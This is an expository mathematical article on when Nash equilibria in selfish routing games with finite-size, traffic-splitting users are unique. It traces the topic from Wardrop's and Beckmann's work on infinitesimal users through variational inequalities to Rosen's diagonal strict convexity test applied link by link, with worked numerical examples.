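# Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in selfish routing games with strictly convex link costs

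## The routing game and its equilibrium conditions

A selfish routing game models several decision makers who share a network. Each has a fixed amount of traffic to send and chooses how to split it over the available routes. The cost of using a link rises with the traffic on it. The model is usually applied to companies that send data over shared lines and to freight carriers that use the same roads. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a division of the traffic in which no decision maker can lower their own cost by changing only their own routes.

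Standard theorems show that at least one such equilibrium exists. Uniqueness is harder to establish, and Shimkin's *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* gives practical reasons to care about it. If there are several equilibria, the model no longer predicts what the network will do, and there are hardly any efficient procedures for finding all of them. A manager who wants to steer users, for example through pricing, also has a much easier job when there is only one equilibrium.

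### Users, links and costs

The network consists of nodes joined by one-way links. Each *user* i has a source node, a destination node and a *demand* dᵢ > 0, the total flow it must send from its source to its destination. User i's own flow on link l is xᵢₗ, which cannot be negative. At every node, each user's flow in must equal its flow out, counting its demand as flow in at the source and flow out at the destination. The *link total* fₗ is the sum of all users' flows on link l.

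Each link has a *unit cost* Tₗ(fₗ), the cost or delay per unit of flow when the link carries fₗ in total. User i's cost on a link is its own flow times the unit cost, xᵢₗ·Tₗ(fₗ), and its total cost is the sum over all links. A common choice for communication lines is T(f) = 1/(C − f), the average delay at a simple queue of capacity C, which goes to infinity as f approaches C. In some versions of the model, users on the same link can have different unit costs. Unless otherwise stated, all users here face the same T on a link, but their objectives still differ because each user counts only the cost of its own flow.

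These users are known as "atomic splittable" players because each controls enough traffic to affect link costs and may split it among routes. The problem is different and easier when users are infinitesimal, with each too small to affect any link's cost.

The simplest network consists of *parallel links*, several links that join the same two nodes. All traffic has the same source and destination, each link is a complete route, and user i's strategy is a list of non-negative numbers xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂, … that add up to dᵢ. Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993) began with this case in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*.

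### Three assumptions about cost

Discussions of uniqueness lean on three properties of the cost functions, and it is easy to run them together.

1. T is strictly increasing: more traffic on the link always means a higher unit cost.
2. T is convex: the rate at which the unit cost rises never falls.
3. The user's link cost is strictly convex in its own flow: with the other users' flow on the link held at r, the function x·T(x + r) is strictly convex in x.

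The first two together imply the third. Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, has the short proof. Differentiate x·T(x + r) with respect to x and the result is

T(x + r) + x·T′(x + r).

The first term is strictly increasing in x because T is. The second term is the product of x and T′, and it is non-decreasing because T′ is non-negative and, by convexity, non-decreasing. Their sum is therefore strictly increasing, and a function whose derivative is strictly increasing is strictly convex.

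Neither of the first two properties alone makes a user's link cost strictly convex. A constant T is convex, but x·T is then linear. A strictly increasing T can flatten out so fast that the user's link cost is not convex. For example, if T(f) = 1 − e^(−f) and nobody else uses the link, x·T(x) is concave for x > 2.

The implication also does not run backwards. T(f) = log(1 + f) is concave, yet x·T(x + r) is strictly convex for every r. For this reason some authors assume less about T. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, only requires that T never decreases and that f·T(f) is convex, which for twice differentiable T means

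2T′(f) + f·T″(f) ≥ 0.

This condition covers every user on the link, including those who share it. A user with flow x, where 0 ≤ x ≤ f and f is the total flow, needs 2T′(f) + x·T″(f) ≥ 0. If T″(f) is non-negative, this holds immediately. If T″(f) is negative, it follows from the condition, because replacing f with x in the second term cannot reduce the sum. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues, in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, call a T with this property "semi-convex", and strictly semi-convex when f·T(f) is strictly convex.

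### Marginal cost

The derivative in the proof above has a name and a plain meaning. User i's *marginal cost* on link l is the rate at which its link cost rises with its own flow:

Tₗ(fₗ) + xᵢₗ·Tₗ′(fₗ).

The first term is the current unit cost, which user i incurs on an extra unit of flow. The second term is the added cost on the flow user i already has on the link, because the extra unit raises the unit cost by T′. This increase also raises the other users' costs, but neither term includes that effect.

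Two users on one link can face the same unit cost but different marginal costs. Suppose T(f) = f² and one user sends 2 units over the link while another sends 1. The total flow is 3, so the unit cost is T(3) = 9 for both, and T′(3) = 6. The larger user's marginal cost is 9 + 2·6 = 21, the smaller user's is 9 + 1·6 = 15, and an infinitesimal user's would be 9.

The marginal cost can be treated as a function of two variables, own flow and the link total. When T is strictly increasing and convex, the marginal cost rises with the total for fixed own flow, and rises with own flow for a fixed positive total. Orda and colleagues assume these two monotonicity properties directly, which lets them treat a wider family of costs than own flow times T. The 1993 uniqueness proof relies on both properties.

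Strict convexity of a user's own link cost does not guarantee that the user's marginal cost rises when others add flow to the link. For example, T(f) = f/(1 + f) satisfies the third assumption but is concave. A user alone on the link with 4 units of flow has marginal cost 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96. If another user adds 1 unit, the first user's marginal cost falls to about 0.94. This cannot happen if T is convex.

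### The Kuhn-Tucker conditions

Fix what everybody else does. User i then has an ordinary minimisation problem with constraints, and the Kuhn-Tucker conditions are the first-order conditions for its solution. On parallel links they say that there is a number λᵢ, the user's *multiplier*, such that for every link l

- if xᵢₗ > 0, the marginal cost on l equals λᵢ;
- if xᵢₗ = 0, the marginal cost on l is at least λᵢ.

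To see why an optimum must satisfy them, suppose the user has some flow on link a and shifts a tiny amount ε to link b. The user's cost changes by about ε × (marginal cost on b − marginal cost on a). At an optimum this change cannot be negative, so a link in use never has a higher marginal cost than any other link. All links in use therefore have the same marginal cost, λᵢ.

Conversely, any flow that satisfies the conditions is optimal for the user, because the cost is convex. Let x be such a flow, let mₗ be its marginal cost on link l, and let z be any other way of sending the same demand. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so the cost of z is at least the cost of x plus the sum over links of mₗ·(zₗ − xₗ). Links that x uses have mₗ = λᵢ, while on unused links mₗ ≥ λᵢ and zₗ − xₗ cannot be negative because xₗ = 0. The sum is therefore at least λᵢ times the total of the differences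 zₗ − xₗ, which is zero because x and z carry the same demand. So the cost of z is at least the cost of x.

Without convexity, a flow can satisfy the Kuhn-Tucker conditions without minimizing the user's cost. Suppose a single user sends 6 units over two identical links with cost per unit T(f) = 1 − e^(−f). The even split satisfies the conditions because marginal costs are equal on both links, but it is a local maximum of the user's cost. Its total cost is about 5.70, compared with about 5.60 for sending 1 unit on one link and 5 on the other.

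A flow for all users is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every user's part of it satisfies these conditions, each with its own λᵢ. Equilibrium can therefore be checked with a finite list of equations and inequalities, without considering every possible deviation. In a general network the same reasoning applies to routes, where the marginal cost of a route is the sum of the marginal costs of its links. Bhaskar and colleagues state that at equilibrium, if a user sends flow along a route, that route's marginal cost to the user is no higher than that of any other route between the same two nodes. Much of the later literature uses a more compact form called a "variational inequality", in which the sum of mₗ·(zₗ − xₗ) is non-negative for every user and every feasible alternative z.

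### Why an equilibrium exists

The existence of an equilibrium follows from a fixed-point theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941. The theorem applies to a map that sends each point of a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in Euclidean space to a non-empty convex subset of that set. If the map's graph is closed, some point belongs to its own image. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*, used the theorem to prove that finite games have equilibria when players may randomise. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved existence for games with suitably concave payoffs. These include the routing game when each player's payoff is the negative of their cost.

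For routing, the set consists of all feasible flows for all users together. The map sends a flow to the set of flows in which every user plays a best response to what the others did in the original one. Then the theorem's conditions have to hold:

- A best response exists, because the cost is continuous and the user's feasible set is closed and bounded.
- The best responses form a convex set, because the cost is convex in the user's own flow. If two splits are both cheapest, so is any mixture of them.
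- The graph is closed, by continuity. When a sequence of flows converges, and best responses to them converge as well, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the flows.

A fixed point is a flow in which every user plays a best response, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Convexity is enough for this, and strict convexity also makes each user's best response unique.

Costs that can become infinite, such as the queueing delay above, require an extra assumption. Without it, two users could each overload the network so badly that neither could reach a finite cost by rerouting alone, which would technically count as an equilibrium. Orda and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that whenever some users have infinite costs, at least one of them can reroute to a finite cost. On parallel links with capacities, this means that total capacity exceeds total demand.

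### A unique best response is not a unique equilibrium

With strictly convex costs, every user has exactly one best response to whatever the others do. Shimkin warns that this does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, and a small game from outside routing shows why.

Two players each pick a number between 0 and 1. The first picks x, the second picks y, and both want to minimise (x − y)². For any given y, the first player's cost is strictly convex in x, with a single minimum at x = y. The same holds for the second player with the roles exchanged. Each player therefore always has a unique best response, but every pair with x = y is an equilibrium, including (0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.7). If the players take turns adjusting, they stop after one move, at the number held by the player who didn't move.

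Strict convexity restricts how a player's cost changes when only that player changes strategy. Two equilibria generally differ in several players' choices at once, and the assumption does not restrict such joint changes. In the example, the first-order conditions 2(x − y) = 0 and 2(y − x) = 0 are the same equation, so they cannot determine both x and y. Since (x − y)² is not a routing cost, the example does not show that routing games have several equilibria, but it proves that a uniqueness theorem needs an argument about how the users' marginal costs change together.

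### Three things "unique" can mean

Authors also differ on what has to be unique. The strongest requirement is unique user flows, where any two equilibria agree on every xᵢₗ. A weaker one is unique link totals, where the equilibria agree on every fₗ but individual users' flows may differ. Harks and Timmermans (2015), in *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, count two equilibria as different if even one user's flow on one resource differs, and treat agreement on the totals as a separate question. The weakest requirement is unique link costs, where every Tₗ(fₗ) is the same in all equilibria. This is the usual claim for infinitesimal users, often phrased as "unique up to induced delays".

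User flows determine the total flow on each link, and these totals determine the link costs. If T is strictly increasing, the costs also determine the totals, since each value of T corresponds to only one total. Recovering user flows from the totals is harder, and with infinitesimal users it can be impossible, because two users can exchange routes without changing any total.

An example from Bhaskar and colleagues shows that the weakest sense of uniqueness can hold when the other two fail. Two nodes are joined by two links, each with constant unit cost 1. Every user's marginal cost is 1 on both links however the flow is split, so every split satisfies the Kuhn-Tucker conditions with every λᵢ = 1. If two users have 1 unit each, they can both use the first link, take one link each, or do anything in between, and each user's cost is always 1. There are infinitely many equilibria, with different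 user flows and different total link flows but the same link costs. Bhaskar and colleagues assume strict semi-convexity to rule out such cases. If T never decreases, this assumption also forces it to be strictly increasing, because f·T(f) would be linear on any interval where T was constant.

### A running example

Two parallel links have unit costs T₁(f) = 1 + f and T₂(f) = 6 + f, and the users' demands add up to 5. Both functions are strictly increasing and convex (straight lines count as convex), so each user's problem is strictly convex and an equilibrium exists. Because both slopes are 1, user i's marginal cost is 1 + f₁ + xᵢ₁ on the first link and 6 + f₂ + xᵢ₂ on the second.

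A user with traffic on both links needs

1 + f₁ + xᵢ₁ = 6 + f₂ + xᵢ₂,

while one who keeps off the second link only needs the left side to be no larger than 6 + f₂. The total demand is 5 whether it belongs to one user, to two, or to a crowd of infinitesimal ones. But the own-flow terms xᵢ₁ and xᵢ₂ depend on how big each user is, so the amount of traffic that ends up on the dearer link can change with the ownership of the flow even though neither cost function does.

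## 1952 to 1985: infinitesimal users and a single convex optimisation problem

The running example is simplest when the 5 units belong to many infinitesimal users. Each user's flow is negligible, so the term xᵢₗ·Tₗ′(fₗ) drops out of its marginal cost, leaving only the unit cost. Engineers and economists analysed this case in the 1950s, about three decades before anyone studied users of finite size who could split their traffic.

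### Wardrop's principle

In 1952 Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, wanted to predict where traffic would go after a road improvement. Planners usually guessed the speeds on the new road and assigned every vehicle to its quickest route. But speed depends on flow, so the reassigned traffic upsets the speeds behind the assignment. Wardrop proposed two criteria for a consistent answer:

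1. All routes in use take the same time, and a single vehicle on any unused route would take longer.
2. The average journey time is as low as possible.

Wardrop thought the first more likely in practice, since traffic should settle once no driver can save time by switching routes. A flow that meets it is now known as a *Wardrop equilibrium*. The idea had forerunners. In *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004) trace the problem back to Kohl in 1841 and Pigou in 1920.

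Wardrop had a complete solution for parallel routes. The journey time on route i with flow q is bᵢ/(1 − q/pᵢ), where bᵢ is the time on the empty route and pᵢ is the flow at which the time becomes infinite. If the routes in use share a journey time t, then every route with bᵢ < t carries pᵢ(1 − bᵢ/t) and the others carry nothing. These flows must add up to the demand. Since each route's flow rises with t once the route is in use, only one t satisfies this. Wardrop presented this as a method of computation, but it also proves uniqueness for parallel links, and the proof works for any strictly increasing unit cost.

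It does not apply to networks where routes share links, because a route's cost does not determine its flow in such networks. Wardrop called the network problem "very complicated" and only suggested applying the same two criteria.

### Beckmann's programme

The solution for networks came from Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND report that Yale University Press published as a book in 1956. They constructed an optimisation problem whose Kuhn-Tucker conditions coincide with Wardrop's first criterion. In their model the amount of travel also responded to its cost. According to Boyce and colleagues, the book discusses fixed demands but does not formulate that equilibrium problem mathematically. The fixed-demand version is the standard one today, and Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, give it as

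minimise Φ(f) = Σₗ ∫₀^fₗ Tₗ(z) dz

over all link totals f that meet the demands.

To get Wardrop's condition out of this, let hᵣ be the flow on route r. The routes between one source and one destination must carry that pair's demand, and no hᵣ can be negative. A little extra flow on route r raises the total on each of its links by the same amount, and the derivative of each integral is Tₗ(fₗ). The derivative of Φ with respect to hᵣ is therefore the sum of the unit costs along r, which is simply the cost of the route. So for each source and destination there is a multiplier λ such that

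- if hᵣ > 0, the cost of route r equals λ;
- if hᵣ = 0, the cost of route r is at least λ.

This is Wardrop's first criterion, except that an unused route may now take the same time as the routes in use. If every Tₗ is nondecreasing, Φ is convex, so the Kuhn-Tucker conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, and the Wardrop equilibria are exactly the minimisers of Φ.

No user incurs Φ as a cost. The users' combined cost is Σₗ fₗ·Tₗ(fₗ), and minimising it gives Wardrop's second criterion. A single user who controlled all the traffic would also minimise this combined cost, and so would equalise T(f) + f·T′(f) across the routes in use, whereas infinitesimal users equalise T(f).

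In the running example, with T₁(f) = 1 + f and T₂(f) = 6 + f, the objective is

Φ = f₁ + f₁²/2 + 6f₂ + f₂²/2, with f₁ + f₂ = 5.

With f₂ = 5 − f₁, the derivative of the objective with respect to f₁ is 2f₁ − 10. It is negative until f₁ reaches 5, so the minimum has all 5 units on the first link. Both links then cost 6, even though the second is empty. Wardrop's original wording excludes this kind of tie, so if it were taken literally, the example would have no equilibrium.

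### What is unique and what is not

Suppose every Tₗ is strictly increasing. The derivative of ∫₀^fₗ Tₗ(z) dz is Tₗ(fₗ), so each integral is strictly convex in its own link total, and their sum Φ is strictly convex in all the link totals together. If two different sets of link totals both minimised Φ, their average would also meet the demands and would give a lower Φ, which is impossible. So the link totals are unique.

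The proof does not require T to be convex. It works for a unit cost such as log(1 + f), or one that flattens out, such as 1 − e^(−f), although the second can make a finite-size user's problem non-convex. It also works for any network shape and any number of sources and destinations.

If the unit costs are merely non-decreasing, Φ is convex but may have flat stretches. Let f and g be two minimisers. Φ is constant on the segment between them, and a sum of convex functions is linear along a segment only if each of them is. The integral for link l is therefore linear between fₗ and gₗ, so its derivative Tₗ is constant there. The two equilibria can have different link totals, but each link has the same unit cost in both. This guarantee no longer holds if some T can fall as traffic rises. Correa and Stier-Moses note that minimisers of Φ are still equilibria in that case, but Φ may have several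 local minima.

Unique link totals do not determine the route flows. Suppose 2 units travel from A to B over either of two identical links, and then from B to C over either of two more. Each link carries 1 unit at equilibrium. All the traffic could stay on the upper links or the lower links throughout, or it could all switch between upper and lower at B. Any mixture of these two patterns gives the same link totals. The ambiguity is very large in real road models. *Network Models of Route Choice*, from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, cites networks with about 10,000 nodes and links and a billion routes in use.

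An equilibrium can also fail to determine which users take which link. If demand in the running example rises to 7, the equilibrium has 6 units on the first link and 1 on the second, both at a cost of 7. If half of the 7 units are cars and half are vans, the unit on the second link can consist of cars, vans or any combination, because every user is indifferent between the two links.

In *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, Jacquot and Wan (2018) let each infinitesimal user split its traffic among the links. Each user minimises its cost minus a utility that depends on the split, such as one that falls with the distance from a preferred split. If these utilities are strictly concave, the equilibrium is unique, including each user's split.

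### Computing the equilibrium

A common objective also helps with computation. In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) described a natural procedure for predicting the effect of a new road, which sends everybody by the quickest route at current speeds, works out the new speeds, and repeats. They expected it to terminate, at least for modest changes to the network, because an equilibrium exists. But the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that the procedure will reach it. With 7 units in the running example, the empty first link is quicker, so all the traffic goes there and its cost rises to 8. The second link now costs 6, so all the traffic moves there, which raises its cost to 13 and returns the first link's cost to 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

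A procedure that lowers Φ at every step cannot cycle like this. Dafermos and Sparrow (1969) treated the traffic problem as an optimisation and used the structure of the network to solve it. Boyce and colleagues credit them with algorithms for nonlinear costs, convergence results, and the terms "user-optimized" and "system-optimizing" for flows that satisfy Wardrop's two criteria. The Frank-Wolfe method (1956), which Correa and Stier-Moses describe as a traditional choice for traffic models, also finds the quickest routes at current costs. But it moves only part of the traffic to them, choosing the fraction that minimises Φ. If all 7 units start on the first link, the method moves 1 of them to the second and finishes in one step.

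### Variational inequalities

Beckmann's programme requires each link's cost to depend only on that link's own traffic, or links to affect each other's costs symmetrically. Junctions violate this condition because vehicles on a side road wait for those on the main road, while side-road traffic barely delays the main road. If the effect of link a's traffic on link b's cost differs from the reverse effect, no function has the link costs as its derivatives, so nothing can replace Φ.

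Smith (1979), in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, dealt with such junction interactions by defining equilibrium directly in terms of link flows. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, recognised the condition as a variational inequality, a form that mathematicians had developed for problems in mechanics. A feasible set of link totals f is an equilibrium exactly when

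Σₗ Tₗ(f)·(gₗ − fₗ) ≥ 0 for every feasible g,

where Tₗ may now depend on the totals of all links. To read it, freeze every link's cost at its level under f. At equilibrium all traffic is already on cheapest routes at these costs, so no other way to meet the demands can have a lower total. Conversely, if some traffic were on a dearer route than necessary, moving it to a cheaper one would produce a g that violates the inequality.

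For uniqueness, the substitute for strict convexity is *strict monotonicity*: for any two different feasible f and g,

Σₗ (Tₗ(f) − Tₗ(g))·(fₗ − gₗ) > 0.

Suppose f and g are both equilibria. Use g as the alternative in the inequality for f, and f as the alternative in the inequality for g:

Σₗ Tₗ(f)·(gₗ − fₗ) ≥ 0 and Σₗ Tₗ(g)·(fₗ − gₗ) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities and changing the sign gives Σₗ (Tₗ(f) − Tₗ(g))·(fₗ − gₗ) ≤ 0. By strict monotonicity, this holds only if f = g.

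When each Tₗ depends only on its own link's traffic and is strictly increasing, the monotonicity sum has a positive term for every link where f and g differ, which gives the earlier result again. The proof also covers some costs that depend on traffic on other links. Suppose a side road costs 1 + 2f₁ + f₂ and a main road costs 6 + 2f₂. Beckmann's integral is not available here, because traffic on the main road affects the side road's cost but not the reverse. If the two totals change by a and b, the monotonicity sum is 2a² + ab + 2b², which is positive unless a and b are both zero, so the equilibrium is still unique.

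### Why finite-size users lack a common objective

Beckmann and McGuire knew that some road users, such as the armed forces and large trucking firms near their terminals, are big enough to affect traffic by themselves. They set these users aside as deviations to be handled by altering the basic model, although the alteration needed is substantial.

The counterpart of Φ would be a function P of all users' flows whose derivative with respect to xᵢₗ is user i's marginal cost on link l. Game theorists call this an *exact potential*. If P exists and is smooth, differentiating it by two users' flows must give the same result in either order. On one link, user j's flow changes user i's marginal cost at the rate

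T′(f) + xᵢ·T″(f),

while user i's flow changes user j's marginal cost at the rate T′(f) + xⱼ·T″(f). The two agree only if the users have equal flows or T″(f) is zero. With T(f) = f² and flows of 2 and 1, the rates are 10 and 8. Infinitesimal users avoid the problem because their own flows are negligible and both rates reduce to T′(f).

A potential can sometimes exist when demands are fixed, because P then only has to match the differences in marginal cost between routes. For example, two users with equal demands on two parallel links have a potential if both links cost f². Harks notes, though, that potentials generally don't exist even with quadratic costs.

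Affine costs are the important exception. If every user faces Tₗ(f) = aₗf + bₗ, then T″ is zero and

P = Σₗ [bₗfₗ + (aₗ/2)·(fₗ² + Σᵢ xᵢₗ²)]

has the right derivatives: bₗ + aₗfₗ + aₗxᵢₗ is exactly user i's marginal cost. Harks credits the convex potential for this case to Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*. Because P is convex, its minimisers are exactly the Nash equilibria. If every aₗ is positive, the squares of the individual flows make P strictly convex in every xᵢₗ, so there is only one equilibrium, and it fixes each user's flow on each link. That is more than Beckmann's programme delivers for infinitesimal users, and it holds in every network. It does depend on the users having the same costs, since different slopes aₗ for different users would generally destroy the symmetry.

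For other costs, the variational inequality can still be used, with marginal costs in place of unit costs. Jacquot and Wan point out that unit costs must then be convex as well as increasing to guarantee that the inequality characterises an equilibrium. The addition argument above would again prove uniqueness if the marginal costs of all users together were strictly monotone, which is the idea behind Rosen's 1965 condition. Increasing unit costs no longer ensure this monotonicity.

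### Many small users

As finite-size users become smaller and more numerous, they should behave more like infinitesimal users. Haurie and Marcotte made this precise in a 1985 article. In the earlier report version, *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (Haurie and Marcotte, 1983), players ship between given sources and destinations and face demand functions at the destinations. Under suitable assumptions, the total flow in their Nash equilibrium approaches that of a Wardrop equilibrium. *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (2012) describes the method as comparing two variational inequalities, one for each kind of equilibrium.

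The comparison is short when n identical users share a source and a destination and divide a fixed total demand equally. Let f be the link totals at a Nash equilibrium and g any other feasible totals. Each user could send gₗ/n over every link l instead. Put this alternative into each user's variational inequality and add up over the users. The unit costs contribute Σₗ Tₗ(fₗ)·(gₗ − fₗ), and the own-flow terms contribute at most (1/n)·Σₗ Tₗ′(fₗ)·fₗ·gₗ. Hence

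Σₗ Tₗ(fₗ)·(gₗ − fₗ) ≥ −(1/n)·Σₗ Tₗ′(fₗ)·fₗ·gₗ.

If the slopes Tₗ′ stay bounded, the right side goes to zero as n grows, leaving the condition for a Wardrop equilibrium. When unit costs are strictly increasing, only one set of link totals satisfies this condition, so the Nash totals must converge to that set.

The running example shows the speed. Its costs are affine with positive slopes, so for every n there is one Nash equilibrium, and identical users must split their traffic identically in it. Each user has 1/n of every link total, so equal marginal costs require

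1 + f₁ + f₁/n = 6 + f₂ + f₂/n.

With f₁ + f₂ = 5, this gives f₂ = 2.5/(n + 1). A single user controlling all the traffic puts 1.25 units on the higher-cost second link. Two users put about 0.83 there in total, nine put 0.25, and ninety-nine put 0.025. When a larger user diverts some of its traffic to the second link, more of its own remaining traffic benefits.

Convergence does not make the equilibrium unique for any given n. Jacquot and Wan stress that their convergence theorems do not need uniqueness, because every sequence of Nash equilibria approaches the same Wardrop equilibrium. A game with many small users could still have several equilibria, but their link totals would have to be close together. The convergence result does not guarantee this when there are only a few large users.

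## 1965: Rosen's uniqueness condition and how it applies to a link

Even with only a few large users, the equilibrium is unique if the users' marginal costs, taken together, are strictly monotone. Rosen proved a somewhat more flexible version of this result for games in general in 1965. In routing, his condition can be checked with a calculation on each link.

### The condition and its proof

Rosen's players maximise concave payoffs. Users in a routing game minimise costs, so the signs are reversed and concavity becomes convexity. Let mᵢₗ(x) be user i's marginal cost on link l when all the users' flows are x. Multiplying all of each user's marginal costs by a positive weight ρᵢ chosen for that user gives the *weighted pseudogradient*, a list with one entry for each user and link. It is used in place of the gradient of a common objective because finite-size users usually have no such objective.

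The costs satisfy *diagonal strict convexity* if, for some choice of positive weights,

Σᵢ ρᵢ Σₗ (mᵢₗ(x′) − mᵢₗ(x))·(x′ᵢₗ − xᵢₗ) > 0

for every two different feasible flows x and x′. With equal weights, this is strict monotonicity of the marginal costs. Rosen's theorem states that a game with this property has at most one Nash equilibrium. This is uniqueness in the strongest sense, since it fixes every user's flow on every link.

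The proof compares the Kuhn-Tucker conditions at two supposed equilibria, as Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) do in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*. On parallel links, write user i's marginal cost at the equilibrium x as its multiplier plus a surplus, mᵢₗ(x) = λᵢ + uᵢₗ. The surplus uᵢₗ is never negative, and it is zero on every link the user uses. Do the same for a second equilibrium x′, with multiplier λ′ᵢ and surpluses u′ᵢₗ. For each user, the inner sum in the definition then equals

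(λ′ᵢ − λᵢ)·Σₗ (x′ᵢₗ − xᵢₗ) + Σₗ (u′ᵢₗ − uᵢₗ)·(x′ᵢₗ − xᵢₗ).

The first part is zero because both flows carry the same demand. In the second part, the products uᵢₗxᵢₗ and u′ᵢₗx′ᵢₗ are all zero, which leaves

−Σₗ (u′ᵢₗxᵢₗ + uᵢₗx′ᵢₗ) ≤ 0.

Multiplying by the weights and adding over users gives a total of at most zero. If x and x′ were different, this would contradict diagonal strict convexity. In a general network, each user has a multiplier at every node instead of just one. They cancel in the same way, because the difference of two flows with the same demand has no net inflow at any node.

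The inequality holds for each user separately, so any positive weights preserve it. The weights do not change the game, since a user whose whole cost is multiplied by a positive constant still prefers the same routes. A proof of uniqueness needs only one set of weights that works.

In the game where two players both minimise (x − y)², no weights satisfy Rosen's condition. If the players change their numbers by a and b, the weighted sum is 2(a − b)(ρ₁a − ρ₂b), which is zero whenever a = b. In the paper's abstract, Rosen states that every "strictly concave game" has a unique equilibrium. That phrase must refer to the condition on all players together, because this game has many equilibria.

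Rosen also showed that, under diagonal strict convexity, the flows converge to the equilibrium from any starting point if every user continually shifts its flow in the direction that lowers its own cost, at a speed proportional to its weight.

### A test with second derivatives

Checking the inequality for every pair of flows is impossible, so Rosen gave a sufficient test based on derivatives. Let G be the Jacobian of the weighted pseudogradient, the matrix of partial derivatives of its entries with respect to each user's flow on each link. The test requires the symmetrised matrix G + Gᵀ to be *positive definite* at every feasible flow, meaning hᵀ(G + Gᵀ)h > 0 for every nonzero vector h.

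This condition is enough because the sum in the definition of diagonal strict convexity is an integral along the line segment from x to x′. Every point on the segment is a feasible flow, since the feasible set is convex. With h = x′ − x, the integrand is hᵀGh, which equals half of hᵀ(G + Gᵀ)h. If hᵀ(G + Gᵀ)h is positive at every point on the segment, the integral is positive.

*Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (2018) notes that the test only has to cover directions h tangent to the feasible set. In routing, these are changes in flow that leave every user's demand unchanged.

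Games whose marginal costs satisfy the unweighted inequality, with zero allowed, are now called "monotone games". Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* that deciding whether a game with polynomial payoffs is monotone is NP-hard, even when the payoffs are cubic in a player's own strategy. Routing games are easier to check because each link contributes to the costs separately.

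### One link at a time

A user's marginal cost on a link depends only on the flows on that link, so every entry of G that connects two different links is zero. Grouping the entries by link therefore makes G block diagonal, with one square block per link. With two users and five links, for example, the ten-by-ten Jacobian splits into five two-by-two blocks. G passes the test exactly when every block does. Orda and colleagues used this structure in 1993.

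On a link with total f, let xᵢ be user i's flow. The entry in row i and column j of the block is

ρᵢ(T′(f) + xᵢT″(f)),

with an extra ρᵢT′(f) on the diagonal. If T is a straight line with slope a > 0 and the weights are equal to 1, then hᵀGh = a(Σᵢhᵢ² + (Σᵢhᵢ)²) on that link. This is positive for every nonzero h, so affine costs pass for any number of users. The convex potential for affine costs gives the same uniqueness result.

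All the links must share one set of weights, as Shimkin stresses, because the proof shows only that each user's sum over all its links is at most zero at two equilibria. It does not restrict the individual terms. For example, a user's terms on two links could be 3 and −4, which add up to −1, as the proof requires. With weights of 5 on the first link and 1 on the second, the total would be 15 − 4 = 11, and the proof would no longer reach a contradiction. Separate weights would also alter the game, because they would change how the user compares the two links.

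Orda and colleagues note that testing each link separately is more demanding than diagonal strict convexity, because it allows flow on one link to change without a matching change elsewhere. On two parallel links, a user who adds flow to one must remove the same amount from the other. If the change on the first link is h, the change on the second is −h, so only the sum of the two blocks needs to be positive definite. Diagonal strict convexity can therefore hold even if one block is not positive definite.

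### Two users and a queue

The queueing cost T(f) = 1/(C − f) shows when the test works. For two users with flows x₁ and x₂ on the link, user 1's marginal cost is (C − x₂)/(C − f)². Differentiating both users' marginal costs gives the link's block, 1/(C − f)³ times the following matrix.

| | Change in user 1's flow | Change in user 2's flow |
|---|---|---|
| User 1's weighted marginal cost | 2ρ₁(C − x₂) | ρ₁(C + x₁ − x₂) |
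| User 2's weighted marginal cost | ρ₂(C + x₂ − x₁) | 2ρ₂(C − x₁) |

The positive factor in front does not affect the result. A two-by-two matrix passes if both diagonal entries are positive and their product exceeds the square of the average of the other two entries.

With C = 10, flows of 3 and 4, and weights of 4 and 3, the rows are (48, 36) and (33, 42). The product of the diagonal entries, 2,016, exceeds the square of the average of the off-diagonal entries, 34.5² = 1,190.25, so the link passes the test at these flows.

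With flows of 9 and 0 and equal weights, the rows are (20, 19) and (1, 2). The diagonal product is now 40 and the squared average is 100, so the test fails. To see why, suppose user 1 reduces its flow from 9 to 8.9 and user 2 raises its flow from 0 to 0.2. User 1's marginal cost rises from 10 to about 12.10 even though it sends less, because user 2's extra traffic brings the link closer to capacity and slows user 1's remaining 8.9 units. User 2's marginal cost rises only from 1 to about 1.36. The sum in the definition is about −0.1 × 2.10 + 0.2 × 0.36, which is negative.

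Different weights can make the link satisfy the condition at a single point. With weights of 1 and 9, the rows at flows of 9 and 0 become (20, 19) and (9, 18), which satisfy it. But the same weights fail badly when the flows are 0 and 9. User 1's weight must be less than about a third of user 2's in the first case and more than about three times user 2's in the second, so no weights work for both if both combinations of flows are possible.

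No fixed weights work for every pair of flows whose total is below capacity. For any choice of weights, as x₁ approaches C with x₂ at zero, the diagonal entry 2ρ₂(C − x₁) shrinks to zero. The product of the diagonal entries therefore also shrinks to zero, while the average of the two off-diagonal entries approaches ρ₁C.

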